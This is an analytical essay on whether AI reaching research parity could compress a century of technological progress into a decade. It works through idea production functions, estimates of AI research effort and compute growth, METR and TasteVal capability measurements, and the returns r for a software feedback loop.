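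In the equation, this example corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 1. If β is above 1, each researcher adds less than before even in absolute terms. The estimates for the whole economy are well above 1, whichever wages one uses, so the objection doesn't account for them. It does apply to chips, where β is 0.2. A researcher today adds many more transistors to a chip than a researcher did in 1971, and it seems odd to say that ideas are getting harder to find. But percentages are the right measure for a claim about compound growth.

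A second objection draws on Ekerdt and Wu, who argued in 2024 that the people best suited to research go into it first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect to this decline. The ten-thousandth copy of an AI system is as able as the first, so λ for AI researchers should be closer to 1, and progress would be faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate.

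Fort and colleagues make the most direct challenge to Bloom and colleagues, who compare research with growth and attribute the whole gap to ideas. Fort and colleagues look separately at how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth. They built a record of all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021 and matched it to patents, which they use as a measure of ideas. Their data show the same overall pattern, with research spending up threefold and growth in sales per worker roughly flat.

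The link from research to ideas has not weakened in their data. Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017, and so did patents that other firms cite and patents that count as breakthroughs. Earlier economists saw a decline partly because they studied publicly listed companies, where patents per dollar did fall. Firms also get more out of additional spending. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 per cent went on to get about 2.6 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 per cent more by the end.

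The link from ideas to growth has not weakened either. In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's saw its sales per worker grow 1.2 points more over five years. In 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. The growth that firms had in common, regardless of their patents, declined from the early 1990s on. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from each other's ideas than they used to, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out.

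They also criticise how Bloom and colleagues estimate β. If growth is slower than expected for any reason, such as regulation or weak competition, the method produces a higher β. It can always match the data because it allows β to vary by industry and period, even though the equation assumes β is constant.

This is good evidence against the idea that American firms are running out of things to invent, but weaker evidence about β. Patents per dollar is an absolute measure, like units of technology per researcher in the example above, so it can hold steady while percentage growth per researcher falls. If every patent added the same amount to technology, the rise in patents per dollar would imply a β below 1, but nobody knows whether every patent does. Patents account for only about a quarter of the growth in patenting firms' sales over the four decades, and Fort and colleagues accept that unpatented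 ideas may be more important than patented ones and may be getting scarcer.

If they are right, a larger research workforce would not exhaust its opportunities so fast, which strengthens the case for a century of discoveries. It does less for the case for a century of TFP growth, because whatever has been holding back firms with plenty of patents could also hold back firms with plenty of ideas from AI.

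Better statistics may not resolve this soon. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of the methods, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn that estimates can be highly uncertain or unreliable because good data are scarce, the equation itself may be wrong, and research inputs and outputs tend to move together. The last problem is especially serious here because effort and technology both rose fairly smoothly over the past century. A smooth rise in both reveals only the ratio of λ to β, and many pairs of values would have produced the same 1.25 per cent.

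### The effort a compressed century would take

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate the required increase in research effort, S, in two stages. To make technology advance ten times as fast immediately, S^0.75 has to rise tenfold, so S has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. But this progress also uses up the easy ideas ten times as fast, so to keep up the pace, effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a total increase of about 620-fold.

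Multiplying 4 per cent by ten years to get 40 per cent ignores compounding. With compounding, growth over the ten years is 48 per cent, which makes the total nearly 1,100-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse later round the requirement to 1,000-fold, so the error doesn't affect their argument.

Research effort would realistically grow smoothly rather than jump by a factor of 21.5 on the first day. Progress would then be slower than required in the early years and would have to be faster in the later years to compensate. MacAskill and Moorhouse solved this version numerically and found that effort would have to grow by around 100 per cent a year, doubling every year for ten years.

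There is also an exact formula. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by β × A^β leaves only effort on the right, so we can add up the effort year by year. If effort jumps by a factor m at parity and then grows at a constant rate g, technology after T years is given by

(A_T/A_0)^β = 1 + β g_0 m^λ (e^(λgT) − 1)/(λg)

Here A_0 is the level of technology at parity, A_T is the level T years later, and g_0 is the growth rate before parity, 0.0125. For the decade after parity, T is 10, and m is 2 because effort doubles at the start. The continuous growth rate of effort is g, so if effort doubles every year, g is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Dividing the natural logarithm of A_T/A_0 by 0.0125 gives the equivalent number of years of ordinary progress.

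The results below are an illustration, not a forecast. The last two columns change λ and set β to 1.6 and 3.2 respectively, so that effort growing by 4 per cent a year still gives growth of 1.25 per cent.

| Effort each year, as a multiple of the year before | Technology after ten years | Years of ordinary progress | The same with λ = 0.5 | The same with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 40 | 28 | 51 |
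| 2 | 3.4 times | 97 | 63 | 119 |
| 5 | 41 times | 297 | 235 | 327 |

In the top row, effort grows ten times as fast as it does now, but the decade still brings only 40 years of progress. Without the initial jump, ten years is too short for technology to catch up with the extra effort. The middle row matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's answer of about one doubling a year.

The bottom row uses the growth rate from the scenario they call conservative, in which effort rises about ten-million-fold in the decade after parity. They report that technology would improve about fiftyfold, equivalent to "more than 300 years" of progress. The formula gives 41-fold and 297 years, probably because the two calculations treat the start of the decade differently.

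The returns to research effort diminish severely. By the end of the decade, effort in the bottom row is nearly 10,000 times as large as in the middle row, but it has produced only about three times as much progress. Still, effort that grows fivefold every year produces well over a century of progress for any λ between 0.5 and 1. Uncertainty about λ matters more in the middle row, where progress ranges from 63 to 119 years. Which row is realistic depends on how fast AI can add to research effort, and on whether laboratories and equipment can keep up.

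### If progress follows the logarithm of effort

The whole table assumes that doubling research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion. With λ at 0.75, that proportion is 68 per cent, whether the world has the equivalent of ten million researchers or ten trillion. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an alternative that the economist Philip Trammell suggested to them.

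Some research tasks are easy to divide among many people. Others have to happen in order, such as a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. A fast-growing AI workforce would take on the divisible tasks first. After a while an extra researcher would have almost nothing useful to do, because everybody would be waiting for results. To represent this, Trammell's version makes the growth rate proportional to the logarithm of effort:

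growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

The constant θ (theta) sets the scale, and the units of S are such that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as in the original equation. There is no fishing-out effect. Each tenfold increase in effort now adds a fixed number of percentage points to growth, where the original equation multiplies growth by 5.6. The two versions start out close together and then separate:

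| Increase in research effort | Speed-up with λ = 0.75 | Speed-up with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 20-fold | 9.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000-fold | 178 times | 6.2 times |
| 10-million-fold | 178,000 times | 13 times |

Both columns omit fishing out, which is why the figures for λ = 0.75 are so extreme. In the full equation, progress would be far below these figures because ideas become harder to find. With the logarithm, a tenfold speed-up takes about 160,000 times as much effort, compared with 21.5 times in the original calculation.

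MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a ten-million-fold increase would produce growth of 19.6 per cent a year. They use a normal rate of 1.5 per cent here, so a tenfold speed-up would be 15 per cent. They concede that the result is so close to this that "the case no longer seems clear", especially with fishing out added back in.

The concession should probably go further, because growth reaches 19.6 per cent only at the end of the decade, once effort has risen ten-million-fold. If effort doubles at parity and then grows fivefold every year, as in the bottom row of the first table, the logarithmic version gives about 76 years of progress over the decade. With fishing out at a β of 2.4, it gives about 39 years, compared with almost three centuries from the same growth in effort in the earlier calculation.

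The logarithmic version does not fit the past. It implies that technology would not have grown at all when research effort was about a quarter of today's level, which, with effort growing at 4.3 per cent a year, was only three or four decades ago. But Trammell's argument is about what happens when researchers become extremely abundant, and past data can't rule it out. If progress followed the original equation up to today's level of effort and the logarithm beyond it, the combination would fit every past observation as well as the original equation does, and would still reduce 297 years to 39.

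The historical data cover a roughly twentyfold increase in research effort over ninety years. Nobody has observed a thousandfold increase, let alone a ten-millionfold one. Effort also grew slowly enough that experiments had time to finish before the number of researchers doubled again, so waiting for results may never have been the main constraint. Data on individual fields have the same limitation, since even the 18-fold increase in chip research took more than forty years.

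A similar doubt applies to the AI systems themselves. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, write that if the effective computing power behind AI keeps growing exponentially, new capabilities could grow exponentially too, by only a constant amount each year, or at any rate in between. They think nobody can say definitively which. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers the world can run, but they allow that there is "room for disagreement" about this.

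Evidence could start to come in soon after parity. At twice today's effort, the original equation predicts TFP growth of about 2.1 per cent a year and the logarithm predicts about 1.9 per cent, a difference too small to detect in such noisy statistics. But at twenty times today's effort, the predictions before fishing out are about 12 per cent and 4 per cent.

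## How fast AI could add to research effort

Human research effort took about ninety years to grow twentyfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research effort could grow by more than that in one year, because it depends on chips and software rather than on how many people train as researchers.

### Where the 25 comes from

Developers train an AI model by adjusting it to enormous amounts of data over weeks or months. They can then run as many copies of it as they have chips for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts its estimate with training. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Algorithms have also improved, so training a model to a given standard takes about a third as much computation each year as it did the year before. Together, these trends are equivalent to a 13.5-fold increase in training computation each year,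 which MacAskill and Moorhouse round down to 10.

A developer can use progress in training to build a smarter model, or a smaller one that is as good as its predecessor and costs less to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume developers build the smaller one, and that tenfold progress in training makes running a model ten times cheaper. Prices seem to support this. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, which are short pieces of text. By early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04 for the same amount, a 500-fold drop.

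Developers also keep buying chips, and the computing power available for running models grows by about 2.5 times a year. The number of copies at a fixed level of ability can therefore grow by

10 (cheaper running) × 2.5 (more computing power) = 25 times a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this an underestimate because it leaves out improvements developers make after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason for longer. Anthropic has informally estimated that these add another threefold gain each year, which would raise the total to 75-fold.

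They say AI effort would grow 600 times faster than human effort, comparing 2,400 per cent a year with 4 per cent. Percentages exaggerate the gap at such speeds. AI effort would double every eleven weeks and human effort every eighteen years, a ratio of about 80. They also say, correctly, that total effort would still grow far faster than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. But 24 per cent a year is well short of the yearly doubling needed for a century of progress in a decade.

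The inference from progress in training models to progress in running them is the least certain step. A footnote in the paper cites a result about the best size for a language model: making the model ten times smaller cuts the computation for training it a hundredfold, because a smaller model also needs less data. By that rule, a tenfold reduction in training computation reduces the computation for running a model only about 3.2-fold, and the number of copies grows 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. The same footnote cites experiments with a simple board game that support a ratio closer to one-for-one. The price data support the higher figure, but using them counts some progress twice, because cheaper chips helped lower prices and are also one reason computing power grows 2.5-fold a year.

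### Newer inputs

Genewein and colleagues collect more recent measurements, many of them by the research group Epoch AI.

| Change per year | Figure used in 2025 | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4.5 times | about 4 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 3 times | 3 to 6 times |
| Fall in the price of running a model of given ability | 10 times | 5 to 13 times |
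| Computing power | 2.5 times (for running models) | about 3.75 times (all uses) |

The figure of 13 is the average yearly fall since 2023 that Emberson and Roodman measured across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. The figure of 3.75 is the product of yearly growth in hardware spending (about 2.5 times) and in the computation a dollar buys (about 1.5 times).

Growth in the number of AI copies can also be calculated without counting cheaper chips twice. The number of copies a developer can run is its spending divided by the price of running one. If spending grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and the price falls by a factor of 5 to 13, the number of copies grows by a factor of 12 to 33. But prices also fall when sellers compete harder, and that can't go on forever. Combining the growth in spending with only better chips (1.5 times) and better algorithms for running models (about 3 times)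 gives a factor of roughly 11. The figure of 25 is still reasonable, though it now looks closer to the top of the range than to the bottom.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two cases for the decade after parity. In the conservative case, AI reaches parity just as an electricity shortage stops training runs from growing, and AI does not start a feedback loop by improving its own software. In the aggressive case, AI reaches parity early, with plenty of room left to scale, and the feedback loop occurs.

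| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | none | 2 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

Both cases assume that progress in training AI carries over one-for-one to running it. Under the less favourable rule from the footnote, the conservative case falls from 5 times a year to about 3.2 times. In the idea production function, that gives about 190 years of ordinary progress in the decade, compared with nearly 300 at 5 times a year. Both figures exceed a century, so whether the claim is true doesn't depend on which rule is used.

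### From copies to researchers

These estimates count copies of AI models, but the argument depends on how much research those copies can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that if a model can do a researcher's work, doubling the number of copies doubles the amount of research done. But copies of one model have learned from the same data, so they know the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. When one copy fails to solve a problem, a thousand more attempts will help only if the failure was partly bad luck and somebody can recognise the right answer.

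Better models may make up for this. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move after four world-class players suggested options. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to show that one stronger player can beat any number of weaker ones. They add that in some fields the best researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues, despite similar brains and education.

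The "hundreds" figure comes mostly from counting citations, which go disproportionately to people who are already famous. Chess is an extreme case because only one move gets played, whereas much research can be split up. Still, people mostly use models close to the best available when they could run many more copies of an old one, which they presumably wouldn't do if numbers were a good substitute for ability. So as models improve, research effort could grow faster than the number of copies. But Genewein and colleagues point out that more capable models may each need much more computation, so there would be fewer of them.

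The estimate also assumes that research keeps a constant share of the world's computing power, which it might not. Genewein and colleagues suggest that cyber-defence, for example, could absorb a great deal of computing power, since attackers and defenders each have to run more AI when the other side does. A one-off loss would matter little. If research's share fell to a tenth of what it was, growth of 5 times a year would make up the difference in about 17 months. A share that halved every year would matter more, cutting growth from 5 times a year to 2.5.

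In AI research, AI researchers would also compete with their own experiments for chips, since both run on the same kind. For this reason, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats research labour and total research effort as separate quantities, and thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back.

Having enough copies is probably the easiest part of matching human research effort with AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with AI equivalent to 100,000 expert researchers, compared with about ten million human researchers. AI would close that hundredfold gap in 17 months if its research effort grew 25-fold a year, or in just under three years if it grew fivefold a year. It is much less certain when a copy will be able to do a researcher's whole job.

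### How close AI is to parity

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse based part of their forecast on this trend. They thought that within three to six years AI might automate many tasks that take an expert a month.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes METR's method, which uses 228 software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a professional would take. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, it was four minutes. By November 2026, time horizons were doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

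The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The data are weakest for long tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that in an earlier 2026 version of the suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

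METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Performance on tasks with checkable answers kept improving exponentially, but models did poorly on the others. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

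Opus 5.5 did much better in an experiment that covers part of what researchers mean by taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a model on. The model being tested wrote no code. It described an experiment, a separate AI agent ran it on a single chip, and the model read the results and decided what to try next, until it had used 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

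Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it would typically take about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only eight problems, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration.

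### Why the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because feedback on a model's work is easier to get for some tasks than for others. In TasteVal, the model is given a problem and a program scores every attempt within hours. An experienced person has to judge the quality of a new test of AI systems or a whole research study, because no comparable scoring exists for them. Developers can also train models far more easily on problems with automatic scoring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where work can be scored this way, and warns that it may not extend to other work.

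AI systems have produced some new ideas, so a complete lack of them can't be the explanation. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results from AI systems, including a proof that solutions to one version of the equations for fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time. Perhaps the cost of checking ideas also matters. A computer can verify each step of a proof for almost nothing, while testing a new training method requires expensive experiments, and a good idea may do worse than the established method until someone has worked out the details. TasteVal's two trends fit this explanation, because models are reaching the experts' level sooner and sooner but are not moving beyond it nearly as fast.

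Results from inside the AI companies suggest that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the work that OpenAI's employees give its models, and Newsroom America reports that the models do worse on this work than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the lengths implied by benchmark scores are 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times those Google measured. If task lengths doubled every four months both on benchmarks and in real work, a factor of 33 would put real work about 20 months behind. Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap is growing. If he is right, AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, so the delay is growing too.

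Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast much faster progress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. That would be parity in a single field, and few of the world's ten million researchers work on AI. AI that can do all white-collar work is closer to what MacAskill and Moorhouse mean by parity, and the forecasters give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

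AI has not yet reached parity, the point at which it can do almost all of the thinking that research requires. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better at checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate even AI research. On this evidence, parity within a few years looks plausible. That would require AI's judgement and choice of problems to improve as quickly as its coding has, and there are too few measurements of either to establish a trend.

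### What would stop the growth

Growth of 5 times a year after parity requires algorithms to keep improving and computing power to keep growing. The table uses the idea production function to show what happens if one of these stops. It assumes Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, and ignores shortages of laboratories and equipment.

| What continues for ten years after parity | Growth of effort per year | Years of ordinary progress |
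|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and better chips, with flat spending | about 4 times | 246 |
| Better chips and rising spending, with no better algorithms | 3.75 times | 231 |
| Better chips only | 1.5 times | 49 |

So the claim could still hold if either the investment boom or progress in algorithms ended, but probably not if both did. They might well end together, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments on chips. If spending stopped growing, progress in algorithms could slow too.

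MacAskill and Moorhouse expect electricity to be the first physical limit on training runs. In 2025 they estimated that the largest runs could grow by another factor of about 10,000 before reaching it, which would take six years at a growth rate of 4.5 times a year. The supply of chips, the amount of training data, and the time signals take to travel between chips could also become limits. These limits apply more to single training runs than to running many copies of a finished model, because the copies can be spread over data centres in different places, though each still needs chips and power.

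Money may run out sooner. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise almost 10,000-fold in a decade, and an industry that began by spending $500 billion a year would then be spending about forty times the world's present output. In the conservative case, computing power only doubles each year. If better chips contribute a factor of 1.5 to that doubling, spending has to rise only 18-fold over the decade. The same industry would then spend about $9 trillion a year, or roughly 8 per cent of present world output. No industry has ever invested on that scale, but it might be worthwhile in an economy where AI did half of all research.

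Developers could also choose to slow down, but an industry-wide delay of a few months would only start the decade a few months later. To rule out a century of progress in the ten years after parity, developers would have to keep research effort from doubling each year for most of that time, which would mean restricting chips and work on algorithms as well as large training runs. Lifland and colleagues, whose forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the pause covered only training, companies could keep buying chips, and research effort might jump when the pause ended.

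## Whether AI that improves AI would accelerate itself

The earlier estimates of AI research effort take as given that algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5 to 5 each year. But designing algorithms is also research, and once AI can do it, each improvement adds to the workforce looking for the next one. Progress in AI could then speed up even without more chips.

### Why photocopiers don't improve photocopiers

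Most technologies do little to speed up their own improvement. A faster photocopier helps offices copy documents, but it hardly helps the engineers who design the next photocopier, because copying was never what slowed them down. Computer chips are a partial exception because engineers design them on computers, but a better chip speeds up only part of the design work, and someone still has to manufacture the new chip.

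In the software feedback loop, AI software that can do AI research would speed up all of the work on its successor, which a developer could install on chips it already owned. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that improved software can be used in research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

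They also estimate that one company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's models.

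A workforce of that size would speed up AI research at first. But each improvement uses up an easy idea, and the speed-up fades if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce.

### What r measures

The returns to research effort, r, describe this balance. r is the number of times AI software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Cumulative effort is all the research done on the software so far, so doubling it takes as much new research as all past research combined.

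Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and doubling the quality of the software doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose also that the latest doubling took a year. If r is 1.5, each doubling of the software needs a 1.59-fold increase in cumulative research, because 2^(1/1.5) = 1.59. The next doubling therefore takes 1.59 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes about 9.5 months. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, so even with twice as many researchers it takes about 16 months.

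| Doubling of software performance | r = 0.7 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 9.5 months |
| Third | 22 months | 7.6 months |
| Fourth | 29 months | 6 months |
| Fifth | 39 months | 4.8 months |
| All five | almost 10 years | 3.3 years |

At an r of 1, every doubling would take a year. At 1.5, the software would become infinitely good after a little less than five years, for the same reason that Kremer's equation gives an infinite population at a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, and nobody knows how much software could improve before then.

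In the idea production function, r equals λ divided by β. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for technology as a whole, 0.75 and 2.4, give an r of 0.31. So the loop can accelerate only if AI software is much easier to improve than most technology.

### Estimates of r

AI that improves AI may well accelerate its own progress. Chan and colleagues rely on *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), in which Ho and Whitfill estimated that r was between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They used historical data on progress and approximated the amount of research by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield.

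The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90 per cent ranges for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last rules out a loop that fades. Measuring research effort by counting authors can also make r look too high or too low. For example, if useful ideas came from a neighbouring field that was growing faster, the count understates how much research effort grew and makes r look too high.

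Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to better ideas may have come from more chips, which would also make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, which would make r too low.

Chan and colleagues calculate what the central estimates would mean if AI did all AI research and nothing else held it back. Their averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software performance then makes progress 2^(1.40 − 1.01) = 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, or roughly a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

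This depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume the rate would less than double. With the same r but a λ of 0.75, the tenfold speed-up takes two and a half years. More importantly, the software has to improve about 60,000-fold instead of 360-fold, and r has to stay above 1 throughout. The loop would still accelerate, but there would be far more time for something to stop it.

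MacAskill and Moorhouse were more cautious in 2025 and gave roughly even odds that the loop of AI improving AI would accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would justify somewhat better odds if their method were sound and only the difficulty of finding new ideas could slow the loop.

### Experiments need chips and time

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and in a software loop the supply of chips doesn't grow. Better software doesn't remove this limit. Each experiment needs less compute, but the largest training runs also become more efficient, and the experiments are meant to inform those runs.

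A company might have enough chips for 100 experiments, each using 1 per cent as much computing power as its largest training run. If a new algorithm makes all training twice as efficient, the company can train a better model. But if a useful experiment still has to be 1 per cent of the size of the largest run, the company can still do only 100 of them, even if it has twice as many AI researchers by then.

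Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments must keep pace with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Developers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and a large AI workforce could find better ways to do so. But the value of some ideas only becomes clear at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. Its gains are fairly small otherwise, so a laboratory that could run only small tests might have dropped it.

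Training also takes time. Ord calls the time each round of the loop takes the generation time, and shows that if it stays fixed, AI can't reach infinite performance in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software would be doubling every two weeks once progress was ten times as fast. The largest training runs can now take three months or more. If each generation still took three months, it would have to be about 100 times as good as the last to keep up that pace.

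Developers can shorten a generation by improving a model they have already trained, or by using more efficient algorithms, which reduce the training needed to reach a given standard. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go. I expect the three-month training run to matter more as a reason for AI companies to prefer improvements that don't need a new run than as a hard limit.

### Cheaper researchers and better ones

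The definition of r treats software performance as one quantity, but developers can use software progress either to run more AI researchers or to build more capable ones. Ho and Whitfill's estimates use training efficiency, and it is unclear how many extra AI researchers would be equivalent to a given gain in training efficiency.

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, but Kasparov's win in a chess game against the world gives some reason to doubt this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore models efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. With chips and human staff fixed, the loop accelerates only if both improve fast enough that each doubling of cumulative research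 more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling on research set by the tasks that only people can do. If only efficiency improves, those tasks hold up research however large the AI workforce becomes. Improving capability alone spreads the same AI workforce over more and more tasks.

Estimated from recent trends, the return on capability is 3.45 (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, the loop accelerated 49 per cent of the time, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's even odds. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. The loop accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

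The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons, so it is too high if Naam is right that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. But there is some margin for error, since capability could improve at a third of the estimated rate and its return would still be about 1.15. The model also leaves out the computing power that training and experiments need, so 49 per cent is probably too high.

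### When people still do part of the work

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. People did the rest themselves or stayed closely involved in it.

The ceiling in *Efficiency vs Capability* shows how much the remaining human tasks matter. It equals

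human research effort × (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The paper uses 0.61. If AI does half the tasks, and there is unlimited AI labour for them, research can then rise about sixfold. If AI does 90 per cent, it can rise about 370-fold, because all the human researchers can concentrate on the last tenth. But if research needs every task in fixed proportions, so that σ is zero, the ceilings are only twofold and tenfold.

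The loop of AI improving AI can accelerate without complete automation, as long as the human share of the work keeps shrinking quickly. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop is far from accelerating. He estimates from current data that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold, but think the newest systems are probably getting close.

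Other technologies could make up for a weak feedback loop in software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy in which progress in one technology helps research in others. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle set off explosive growth, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

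Two weak loops can combine into one that accelerates. Suppose a fixed share of AI researchers works on software, with an r of 0.7, and the rest work on chips, with an r of 0.5. Both values are below 1, so neither loop would accelerate alone. But better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers, so doubling cumulative research on each produces 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 doublings of the workforce, and the combined loop accelerates.

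The real figure for chips could be much higher than 0.5. Bloom and colleagues' β of about 0.2 for chips implies an r of 5 if λ is 1, although their measure of research spending includes equipment as well as people. But this loop depends on factories, so it would accelerate over years rather than months, which is still soon enough to matter for a claim about a decade.

### Speed-ups measured so far

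AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) groups its evidence into inputs, such as the cost of AI agents compared with staff pay; process, such as measures of research activity; and outputs, such as code changed, experiments run and model capability.

OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025. But OpenAI also had far more computing power by then, and it warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures.

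Agents are also much better at some parts of the job than others. In the November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning.

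The loop depends on whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR spent 11 weeks studying this question at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

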